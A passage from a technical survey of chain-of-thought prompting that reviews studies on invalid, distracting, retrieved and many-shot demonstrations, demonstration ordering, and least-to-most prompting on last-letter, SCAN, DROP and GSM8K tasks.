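This mostly reconciles the two experiments, since shuffling breaks the connection between a question, its reasoning and its answer, while the invalid rationales preserve it. But it doesn't explain why shuffling the questions, which also leaves every rationale unrelated to its question, lowered accuracy on MultiArith by only 18 points. The drop may have been limited because MultiArith is easier and each shuffled rationale was still an intact solution to some problem.

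The validity of demonstrations made even less difference in the next generation of models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid GSM8K demonstrations and found that they barely changed accuracy. With them, ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 89.5%.

### Strong models and the format of the answer

If a model reasons as well after invalid demonstrations as after valid ones, it may not need demonstrations at all. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this on GSM8K and MATH with open-weight models, mostly from 2024, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. All their prompts told the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box and to reason step by step, so they compared zero-shot with few-shot chain of thought.

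The eight GSM8K demonstrations from Wei and colleagues seemed to help every time because of a flaw in the scoring script. Cheng and colleagues used the evaluation software OpenCompass, which takes the last number in the output as the answer. After demonstrations that end with "The answer is 11", models also end with their answer. Without them, a model might put the correct answer, 18, in a box and then add a sentence containing another number, so the script would mark the response wrong. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the box, zero-shot prompting outperformed all the few-shot prompts in the comparison.

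They also masked parts of the demonstrations with "xxx", this time with the original script:

1. Masking only the questions lowered accuracy.
2. Masking the questions and the reasoning, but leaving "So the answer is ...", lowered it further.
3. Masking everything returned it to the uncorrected zero-shot level.

The original script can't distinguish a badly placed answer from a wrong one, so these drops alone don't show what the model lost. But the corrected zero-shot scores show that the models could already solve the problems. A closing phrase with no reasoning before it probably helped by making the answer easier to extract.

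Cheng and colleagues also tested whether better demonstrations could improve the reasoning itself. Using the corrected script, they compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations from the training data, including random choice, similarity to the test question, complexity-based selection, and methods that balance similarity and variety. They did not test Auto-CoT. In most cases the selected demonstrations did no better than zero-shot prompting, and often they did worse. When the researchers varied the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models, a few combinations beat zero-shot on GSM8K by about 0.2 points, or two or three questions. On MATH, nearly every combination scored below zero-shot.

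Demonstrations still helped weaker models when the corrected script was used. Accuracy rose significantly for Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, but not for Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 1.5B. Training seems to matter more than size, since demonstrations helped an older model with 7 billion parameters but not a newer one with 1.5 billion. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many step-by-step solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add nothing. This would also explain why demonstrations did improve accuracy in 2022.

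Demonstrations written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max or DeepSeek-R1, generally worked a little better than the traditional eight. With six from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5 72B scored slightly higher on MATH than it did zero-shot. But in most settings the model did about as well without demonstrations, which also made the prompt much shorter.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore demonstrations. Replacing half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually did little harm, and Qwen2.5 7B gave the demonstrations low attention weights. However, the paper's error counts suggest that the models do not ignore demonstrations completely. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same GSM8K accuracy with eight demonstrations as with none, but many of its mistakes were different. It got 91 questions wrong with both prompts, 92 only without demonstrations and 91 only with them, so the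 demonstrations changed the result on 183 questions. Almost any change to a prompt can alter some answers, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reasoning in the demonstrations.

### Logic problems and distracting details

Those experiments covered only mathematics. Demonstrations helped more on the logic problems in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). That study tested eight demonstrations with rationales on ProverQA, where a model has to decide what follows from a list of stated facts.

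They also tested whether a correct demonstration can be harmful. They added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations' questions and shuffled the order of the facts, but left the rationales and answers as they were. If a demonstration says that Alice is a famous musician, for example, the altered version might add that Bob is one too. The reasoning is still correct. These are the accuracies on the hardest problems:

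| Model | No demonstrations | Eight clean | Eight altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Clean demonstrations raised Qwen2.5 72B's score by 15.9 points, although the same model had gained almost nothing from them on MATH. The finding about mathematics therefore doesn't hold for every kind of reasoning. Some of the gain may still come from format, or from prompting the model to write out steps. Among the 2026 models, two gained from clean demonstrations and two lost slightly.

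The altered demonstrations had the same layout, rationales and answers as the clean ones, so a model that used them only for format should have scored the same with both. Qwen2.5 14B lost 6.9 points, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.9, falling below its score with no demonstrations. The larger and newer models lost much less.

The effect was much stronger on a simpler task, judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Qiu and colleagues edited reviews to reverse their meaning, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. With 32 edited examples instead of the originals, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing examples with irrelevant sentences such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy only slightly. The model had apparently learned something misleading from correct examples, perhaps that this kind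 of wording signals a reversal. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

### Long reasoning traces as demonstrations

Reasoning models write long solutions without being asked, so a short demonstration might interfere with something they already do well. DeepSeek raised this concern about R1, and OpenAI's guidance for its reasoning models advises against chain-of-thought prompts.

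An early test by Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found the opposite. It used smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Five demonstrations raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition that gives strong high-school students 30 difficult questions a year. A single demonstration worked better than five.

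However, the scores without demonstrations look too low. Ge and colleagues report 6.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, but a different group measured 42.0% for the same model on the 2025 exam. Without demonstrations, many of Ge and colleagues' outputs contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, while others were full of repeated self-corrections. On AIME, the 32B model corrected itself an average of 414 times per question without demonstrations and fewer than three times with them. The demonstrations may have mostly repaired a faulty setup. The 8B version, the only DeepSeek model with reasonable AIME accuracy without demonstrations, fell from 36.7% to 23.3% when given them.

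The 42.0% comes from *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which gave reasoning models the best demonstrations the researchers could find. They searched 114,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning and retrieved those whose embeddings were closest to the test question's. All five models tested did best with no demonstrations, both on AIME 2025 and on the hardest part of GPQA. One demonstration lowered AIME scores by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered them by up to 35. On GPQA, scores fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three.

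Wang, Liang and colleagues give two explanations: the model copies steps that don't apply, or it fails to transfer a strategy that does. In an example of failed transfer, the question is how to seat people on 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The retrieved solution lists the forbidden arrangements for a related problem, and the model could have done the same for three people in a row. Instead it assumed that no two people may sit next to each other, which is a much stricter rule. In a physics example, the demonstration calculates how far an unstable particle travels before it decays:

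$$\tau_{\text{rest}} = \frac{\hbar}{\Gamma}, \qquad \tau_{\text{lab}} = \gamma\,\tau_{\text{rest}}, \qquad d = \beta c\,\tau_{\text{lab}}$$

The lifetime at rest, $\tau_{\text{rest}}$, has to be multiplied by $\gamma$ because time passes more slowly for a fast-moving particle. The model skipped that step on the new problem, so the distance it calculated was too short by a factor of $\gamma$.

Their main example of copying is less convincing because the step in question is correct. The question asks about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. A demonstration about a different problem splits the same digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, which Wang, Liang and colleagues call a misapplied shortcut. The eight digits add up to 36,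 and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even because the total is even. It cannot be 22, since four different digits would then have to add up to 7, so the two sums must be equal. The model may still have copied the step without justifying it.

They then tested where in the process the harm occurs. If $x$ is the question, $D$ the demonstrations, $z$ the model's reasoning and $y$ its answer, then

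$$P(y,z \mid x,D) = P(z \mid x,D)\;P(y \mid x,z,D)$$

The demonstrations can affect both factors. In a second version, the model wrote its reasoning with the demonstrations in the prompt, then answered from only the question and that reasoning. This version scored higher than ordinary one-demonstration prompting but lower than prompting with no demonstrations. Removing the demonstrations before the answer therefore avoided only some of the harm, and the rest probably came from the reasoning they had already influenced.

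Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the demonstration's reasoning out of the final prompt altogether:

1. The model compares the demonstration's question with the new one, without solving either.
2. It reads the demonstration's solution and extracts strategies that might transfer.
3. It solves the new question using those strategies, without seeing the original solution.

An extended version then has the model look for faults in its solution and revise it. The results below are averages over five runs on AIME 2025. The last column shows a vote over 32 ordinary samples without demonstrations.

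| Model | No demonstrations | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Voting used roughly as many calls as revision and did slightly better on all three models, but on GPQA revision beat voting on two of the three. The revision scores are also slightly inflated, because each uses the number of revisions that scored best on the test. The method turns a loss into a gain, but much of that gain may come from extra computation rather than from the demonstration.

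### From 16 demonstrations to 128

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that reasoning models can benefit from very large numbers of demonstrations. They gave each model between 16 and 128 demonstrations, using the solutions supplied with the datasets. On the geometry problems in MATH, Qwen3 14B scored 66.18% with 16 demonstrations and 73.07% with 128. Models not trained to reason at length, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse with more demonstrations.

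Qwen3 14B's whole gain on geometry came from the last doubling of demonstrations, as it scored 65.76% with 32 and 65.14% with 64. The evidence from number theory is stronger. With a new set of demonstrations in five random orders, the model's average score rose steadily from 86.3% to 88.1%, 88.9% and 91.2%. But on DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels, its score fell from 76.0% with 16 demonstrations to 72.7% with 128. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 scored between 74.7% and 76.0% on geometry however many demonstrations it had.

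To test whether the models were learning from the rationales, Chung and colleagues replaced every rationale with a copy of the one from the first demonstration and kept the questions and answers the same.

| Model | Rationales | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Correct | 57.62 | 67.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | One copied throughout | 57.62 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | Correct | 66.17 | 73.07 |
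| Qwen3 14B | One copied throughout | 67.01 | 70.56 |

Chung and colleagues take the lower scores at 128 as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the rationales. This evidence is weak because the differences are about 6 and 12 questions out of 479. When almost every rationale belonged to a different problem, the 8B model kept 8.1 points of its 9.4-point gain, and the 14B model kept about half of its gain. In 2022, a similar mismatch had cut text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith by more than half. Newer models apparently benefit from other parts of a long prompt, such as the questions and answers, as well as from the rationales.

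### Why one experiment found harm and the other a benefit

Wang, Liang and colleagues and Chung and colleagues both tested Qwen3 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict. Almost everything else was different:

| | Wang, Liang and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 to 3, the closest matches to each question | 16 to 128, not matched to the question |
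| Rationales | R1 traces, on average 6,100 tokens for AIME and 3,000 for GPQA | Dataset solutions, at most about 1,000 tokens each on average |
| Test questions | 30 from AIME 2025, 198 from GPQA | 479 in geometry, 540 in number theory |
| Comparison | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |

Both results can be true because the experiments used different baselines. One compared a few demonstrations with none, and the other compared 128 with 16. A model could lose accuracy with the first few demonstrations and recover some or all of it with a hundred more. Chung and colleagues give no zero-shot scores, so their results don't show that Qwen3 14B needs any demonstrations for geometry.

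AIME's small size is a lesser concern. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the exact losses are uncertain, but all five models lost accuracy on both benchmarks.

Length probably contributed to the harm. Three AIME demonstrations with their answers take up about 20,700 tokens on average, and the prompt and output together were limited to 32,000. That leaves around 11,000 tokens for the model's reasoning, which may be too few for a hard problem. A long prompt can also shorten the reasoning even when plenty of tokens remain. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long input reduced Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning on MATH problems from 8,003 tokens to 3,762.

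Shorter reasoning does not always lower accuracy, though. Qwen3 14B wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens on geometry with 128 demonstrations than with 16, and got more answers right. Whether shorter reasoning hurts accuracy may depend on how hard the problems are. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without the usual final training, found that longer demonstrations generally raised scores on MATH. The model's developers still used no demonstrations for harder problems, because demonstrations could limit how long the model reasoned.

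The way the demonstrations were chosen is another likely cause, and Chung and colleagues tested it separately.

### Similar questions with correct solutions

Auto-CoT's developers blamed the harm from similar questions on mistakes in the model's own rationales. Chung and colleagues found that similar questions can also do harm when their solutions are correct. For each test question, they chose as examples the training questions with the most or least similar embeddings and kept the original solutions. Similar examples worked better for sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they were consistently worse than dissimilar or unselected examples, averaged over five models.

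Problems with similar wording often belong to the same category but can need different methods. One test question gives a right triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at a right angle and divides it into two pieces, and the question asks for the length of the longer piece. The longest side is 100, so the piece is $80^2/100 = 64$. The retrieved demonstration also describes right triangles with labelled points, but these have angles of 60 degrees, so its solution halves 24 to get 12 and halves again to get 6. Halving doesn't help with the test question, so a less similar problem that used the right method would have been a better demonstration.

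This makes it more likely that close matching, and not only length, hurt accuracy on AIME. It also gives a reason to vary the questions even when the answers are known to be correct. Separating the causes would require testing one reasoning model with zero, one, three, 16 and 128 demonstrations, using short and long rationales and matched and unmatched questions.

### Rationales in the model's own words

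The source of a rationale can matter more than whether its answer is right. Chung and colleagues compared demonstrations taken from the dataset's solutions with demonstrations the models had written themselves. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6% when given the dataset's correct solutions and 35.6% when given its own solutions, all of which had wrong answers. With 90 demonstrations, the gap shrank to about three points.

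Qwen3 14B also did better on number theory with its own rationales, whether right or wrong. It scored 94.4% with 128 of them and 91.2% with the dataset's. Chung and colleagues argue that a model can more easily follow reasoning that resembles its own. The dataset's solutions may also be shorter than those the model would normally write, which could lead it to skip steps.

Rationales from a stronger model were not reliably better than a model's own. On number theory, Qwen3 8B scored 86.3% with 16 rationales written by the 14B model and 83.6% with 16 of its own. With 128 rationales, it scored 81.2% with the 14B model's and 88.5% with its own. Having a model write its own demonstrations, as Auto-CoT does, may therefore improve accuracy as well as save labour, at least for models that still benefit from demonstrations.

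### The order of the demonstrations

Adding demonstrations usually makes their order matter less in classification tasks. Chung and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning tasks: the standard deviation over five random orders grew with the number of demonstrations. The pattern was less clear when they repeated the experiment with new demonstrations. For Qwen2.5 14B on geometry, the deviation rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90, but for Qwen3 14B on number theory, it was 0.9 with 16 and 0.8 with 128. Five orders are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

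They suggest that a good order moves gradually from one idea to the next, as a textbook does. To measure this, they compute an embedding $e_i$ for each complete demonstration and treat the sequence as a path. The angle at each point is

$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{(e_i - e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1} - e_i\rVert}\right)$$

A path's curvature is the sum of the angles at which it turns, where continuing straight ahead counts as 0° and doubling back counts as 180°. Among random orders of 128 demonstrations, those whose paths had lower curvature tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of -0.55.

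Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for an order with low curvature. Despite its name, it arranges a given set of demonstrations and does not choose them. It works in three steps:

1. **Compute a cost for every pair.** The cost is higher if two demonstrations are far apart, or if an estimate suggests that placing one after the other would cause a sharp turn.
2. **Find a cheap route through all of them.** Checking every possible order for the lowest curvature would take far too long, so the method treats the task as a travelling salesman problem and settles for a good route. It starts by always moving to the cheapest next demonstration, then improves the route by reversing sections of it.
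3. **Cut the route at its longest link.** This turns the loop into a sequence. The method repeats the search from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest result.

Across two models, three tasks and four prompt sizes, the new order improved accuracy in 18 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in five. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for gpt-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. Many of the changes were small. For example, Qwen3 14B's accuracy on number theory with 128 demonstrations fell from 90.93% to 90.74%, which is one fewer correct answer.

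In a more controlled test, Chung and colleagues compared the smooth order with one that used the same demonstrations and kept similar ones close together, but made the turns as sharp as possible. The smooth order was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by up to 7.7 points. This is good evidence that order affects accuracy, but the alternative was a deliberately bad arrangement. On number theory, the smooth orders from this test beat the original order in only four of eight comparisons.

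## Least-to-most prompting: solving subproblems in order

A test question may require the same procedure as the demonstrations in the prompt but with many more steps, as the longer last-letter lists did. Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting for problems like these, which are harder than any of the demonstrations. The model splits the problem into easier subproblems and solves them in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next subproblem.

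The name comes from educational psychology. *Using Non-Violent Discipline Tools*, a paper on child discipline, describes least-to-most prompting as giving increasingly intrusive help. An adult starts with a visual or spoken reminder and moves on to gestures, modelling and physical guidance only if the child needs them. The language-model technique resembles this only loosely, because the child gets more help with the same task, while the model works through subproblems that usually get harder, with only its own earlier answers to help.

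### Problems harder than the examples

Easy-to-hard generalisation is the ability to solve harder problems after learning from easy examples. *DART* (2026) defines one problem as harder than another if its shortest solution is longer, so a list of twelve words is harder than a list of three. The ability matters because people can only label or demonstrate problems they can solve themselves, so a model has to extend what it learned from those to solve problems that people can't.

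Most of this research concerns training, and recent results are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training Qwen models on 802 easy problems improved results on harder problems of the same kind with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports a more limited benefit across six benchmarks, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew.

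The two papers measure difficulty differently, which may explain some of their disagreement. The Qwen experiment used the complexity of the problem itself, while the other paper estimated difficulty from how models performed on each question. A question can be hard by the second measure because it requires an unfamiliar fact, which practice on easy questions would not supply.

Least-to-most prompting does not change the model's parameters, so "easy" describes only the demonstrations in the prompt. The training data may have included much longer problems. Success therefore shows that a short prompt can get a model to extend a procedure to longer problems, but not that problems of that length were absent from its training.

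### The two stages

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about a water slide. Amy takes 4 minutes to climb to the top and 1 minute to slide down, and the slide closes in 15 minutes. How many times can she slide before it closes? The method needs three calls to the model:

| Call | What the prompt contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstrations of decomposition, then the whole problem | The subquestion "How long does each trip take?" |
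| 2 | Demonstrations of solving, the facts about the slide, the subquestion | 4 + 1 = 5 minutes |
| 3 | Demonstrations of solving, the facts, the subquestion with its answer, the original question | 15 / 5 = 3 times |

In general, let `D_dec` be the demonstrations of decomposition and `D_sol` the demonstrations of solving. Let `Q` be the question and `c` the facts that come with it, though `c` may be empty. The plus sign joins pieces of text.

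```
LEAST-TO-MOST(c, Q)

  # Decomposition: one call
  q[1], ..., q[n-1] = MODEL(D_dec + c + Q)
  q[n] = Q

  # Solving: n calls
  solved = ""
  for i = 1 to n:
      a[i]   = MODEL(D_sol + c + solved + q[i])
      solved = solved + q[i] + a[i]

  return a[n]
```

The prompt grows with every solving call because it includes all the earlier subproblems and their answers. The final subproblem is the original question. Each answer can contain its own chain of thought, and the method can be combined with self-consistency, but Zhou and colleagues require neither.

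The list of subproblems stays fixed after the first call, so if the model leaves out one it needs, no later call adds it. A wrong answer to one subproblem also stays in the prompt for all the later ones. Fixing the list early did not seem to hurt accuracy in a later test on GSM8K. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that gpt-3.5-turbo scored 65.1% when it listed all its subquestions in advance and 62.9% when it chose each one after answering the previous one. The second method also used more than twice as many tokens.

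For some tasks, the model can do both stages in a single call. The prompt for GSM8K contains one demonstration, which asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has 5 and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The rationale lists two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them in order, with 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 7 = 12.

This single-pass version is much closer to ordinary chain of thought. In both cases the model writes one continuous text, and every earlier result is available to later tokens. The single-pass version only adds a list of subquestions at the start.

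### Last letters, one word at a time

Both methods demonstrate last-letter concatenation with the same two questions, "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning". They also use the same rationale for the two-word list, which is that the last letters, k and e, make "ke". This list is the base case, which the model can solve without an earlier answer.

The rationales differ only for three words. The chain-of-thought rationale starts afresh, finds k, e and g, and joins all three. The least-to-most rationale starts from the earlier answer, "ke", finds the g in "learning" and adds it to make "keg". This is the recursive step, which turns any longer list into a shorter one plus one more word:

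$$L(w_1,\dots,w_n) = L(w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}) \oplus \text{last}(w_n)$$

Here $L$ is the answer for a list, $\text{last}(w_n)$ is the last letter of word $n$, and $\oplus$ joins two strings.

Suppose the new list is "club, pizza, cloud, grape". The decomposition stage produces shorter lists that grow by one word at a time. Solving can start with two words, because the base case covers them:

| Subproblem | Earlier answer it uses | New letters | Answer |
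|---|---|---|---|
| club, pizza | None | b, a | ba |
| club, pizza, cloud | ba | d | bad |
| club, pizza, cloud, grape | bad | e | bade |

With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model gets all four words at once. It writes that the last letters are b, a, d and e, then joins them in one step. For twelve words it has to join twelve letters, although the demonstrations only join two or three. With least-to-most prompting, the model's last step is always to add one letter to an existing string, however long the list is.

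Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on 500 random lists of each length. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 | 19.2 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 | 36.6 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 | 42.2 |

With question-answer pairs and no rationales, the model solved none of the lists at any length.

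A shortage of demonstrations doesn't explain the gap. At twelve words, chain-of-thought prompting with eight demonstrations was only about half as accurate as least-to-most prompting with two. But least-to-most prompting also made a separate call for each subproblem and wrote out every intermediate string, so the model generated far more text, and adding demonstrations doesn't control for that difference.

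Least-to-most prompting still failed on about a quarter of the twelve-word lists. Most of the mistakes that Zhou and colleagues examined came from joining the strings, often by dropping a letter, rather than from misreading the end of a word. That may be because models read and write tokens, which makes a string of unrelated letters hard to copy exactly. Once the model drops a letter, that letter is missing from every later answer, so accuracy depends on how reliably the model handles each step.

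### SCAN and its length split

The most striking result in the least-to-most paper comes from SCAN, a test of whether a model can combine familiar words in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built it from commands in simplified English that a model has to translate into actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump opposite left | turn left, turn left, jump |
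| jump around right | turn right and jump, four times |
| jump thrice | jump, jump, jump |

The words "and" and "after" join two commands. "Walk after jump" means that the jump comes first.

The whole language is small. It has 13 words and 34 basic phrases, such as "jump" and "walk around left". Each phrase can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 commands. Two of these can go together in any combination, with either "and" or "after", so the total is

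$$102 + 2 \times 102^2 = 20{,}910$$

When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random and trained recurrent neural networks on 80% of them, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. The length split uses the 16,990 commands with up to 22 actions for training and the 3,920 with 24 to 48 actions for testing. The best network averaged only 20.8% accuracy on this split.

Part of that network's difficulty was ending its output at the right point. When Lake and Baroni gave it the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose to 60.2%. But accuracy still fell from 95.8% on commands requiring 24 actions to 22.8% on those requiring 48.

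The length split also keeps phrases like "jump around left thrice" out of the training data, because they take 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 actions. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80% of the test commands contain such a phrase. The test therefore requires the network both to produce longer outputs and to interpret a combination of words it has never seen.

For least-to-most prompting, Zhou and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations of how to split a command and fourteen of how to translate one. Take the command "look around right thrice and walk twice", which Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, use to explain the method. The decomposition stage splits it into four subcommands. The model then translates them in order, using a notation from the programming language Python:

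```
look right                 "TURN RIGHT" + "LOOK"
look around right          ("TURN RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4
look around right thrice   ("TURN RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3
walk twice                 "WALK" * 2
```

Finally, it translates the whole command by joining the last two results:

```
("TURN RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3 + "WALK" * 2
```

The plus sign joins sequences and the asterisk repeats them. A script expands the expression into 26 actions. The notation also keeps the prompt short, which mattered because models in 2022 could process only a few thousand tokens at a time.

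These are the accuracies on the length split in per cent:

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

Two models that solved nothing with chain-of-thought prompting solved most of the commands with least-to-most prompting. The scores for one of them, text-davinci-002, come from only 100 commands, but the gaps are far too large to be chance. Both models still made many more mistakes than code-davinci-002, so a good decomposition did not make up for a weaker model.

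The best model failed on 13 of the 3,920 commands. In six, it misinterpreted "twice" or "thrice" after "around". In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order.

### How much of the grammar the prompts supply

Zhou and colleagues knew the SCAN grammar when they wrote their prompts, so they could choose examples that covered it. Drozdov and colleagues explain that this was easy because about 20 rules generate all the commands, and the words that modify or join them have a fixed order of precedence, like operations in arithmetic. About a dozen examples are enough to show how to translate every command. Zhou and colleagues contrast their 14 demonstrations with the more than 15,000 examples used to train specialised systems, but those systems had to infer rules that the demonstrations were chosen to show.

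The decomposition prompt includes "look around right thrice and walk", which contains the kind of phrase missing from the training data. This example shows how to split the command but not which actions to take. However, the split shows that "thrice" applies to all of "look around right", which Lake and Baroni's networks had to infer without an example.

The Python notation also makes the task easier. For "look around right thrice", the language model only has to add `* 3` to an expression it already has, and the script does the repetition. A recurrent network has to write all 24 actions, more than in any training example.

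Still, code-davinci-002 scored 16.2% with the chain-of-thought prompt, which also contained worked translations, so those demonstrations were not enough by themselves. Breaking the command into parts and reusing their translations clearly helped. The result is strong evidence that a model can apply rules from a prompt to commands longer than any in the prompt, but weak evidence that it can discover those rules.

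Models trained on SCAN examples still have difficulty with longer commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), models did worse on commands with more than 26 actions than on those with 24 to 26, whether they were trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave better results overall.

### Reading comprehension and word problems

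SCAN and last letters have obvious subproblems. Zhou and colleagues also tested code-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on questions from DROP, a reading test in which the answer often requires counting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. They divided the DROP questions into those about American football and the rest. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Prompt | DROP, football | DROP, other | GSM8K |
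|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.77 | 43.86 | 16.38 |
| Question-answer pairs | 62.73 | 58.78 | 17.06 |
| Chain of thought | 59.56 | 74.77 | 60.87 |
| Least-to-most | 73.42 | 82.45 | 62.39 |

On DROP, least-to-most prompting gained 13.9 points over chain of thought on football questions and 7.7 points on the others. The test included 1,862 football questions and 3,988 others, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gains to how easily most DROP questions break down. For example, one question in the dataset is how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half, which can be answered by finding how many each team kicked and adding the two numbers.

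The gain on GSM8K was only 1.5 points, or 20 questions out of 1,319. The paper's text misprints the chain-of-thought score, but its tables give 60.87%. Each prompt had one demonstration, the problem about Elsa and Anna's apples, and the prompts differed mainly in whether that demonstration listed the subquestions first. Both scores are close to the 59% to 63% that other papers report for the same model with eight hand-written demonstrations.

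The average hides a difference between short and long problems. Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions by the number of steps in the dataset's solutions. The numbers of questions below follow from their percentages:

| Steps | Questions | Chain of thought (%) | Least-to-most (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 76.68 | 74.53 | −7 |
| 3 | 370 | 67.29 | 68.91 | +6 |
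| 4 | 298 | 59.39 | 59.73 | +1 |
| 5 or more | 325 | 39.07 | 45.23 | +20 |

The changes on problems with two, three and four steps cancel out exactly, so all the net gain comes from problems with at least five steps. One would expect this from a method meant for problems harder than its demonstration, which has two steps. A short problem may not need a plan, and writing one gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

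The evidence is modest. The loss on two-step problems is only seven questions and could easily be due to chance. The 6.2-point gain on the longest problems is more convincing, but a different demonstration might have changed it by several points. Even with least-to-most prompting, the model got more than half of those problems wrong.

Later models such as GPT-4o, which scored above 92% with the bare instruction, leave the method little room to improve scores on GSM8K.

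### Is finding the subproblems the hard part?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gain on GSM8K to the difficulty of finding a good decomposition. They report that models could solve almost all GSM8K problems when given the correct subproblems. In their view, once someone has broken a math problem into parts they can solve, they have essentially solved it.

But correct subproblems can contain much of the solution. In the earlier problem about Sloane's shop, customers came on three days, and the model gave the three-day total as the number for the third day. A person could add the subquestion "How many customers came on the first two days together?", which makes it almost obvious that the next step is to subtract this number from the total. If the model then answers correctly, it may be because the person did the hardest reasoning. That supports Zhou and colleagues' point, but it doesn't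 show how often the model's own decompositions are at fault.

Wu and colleagues tested the two stages separately by using different models for each. One model wrote up to three subquestions, and another answered them and then the original question. They used gpt-3.5-turbo and Vicuna-13B, a much weaker open-weight model. These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Wrote the subquestions | Solved the problem | Accuracy (%) |
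|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo | 65.13 |
| Vicuna-13B | gpt-3.5-turbo | 62.93 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Vicuna-13B | 28.13 |
| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | 28.51 |

Using the weaker model to write the subquestions lowered the score by about 2 points, while using it to solve the problem lowered the score by 37. This suggests that solving is harder than writing the subquestions, at least for a weak model.

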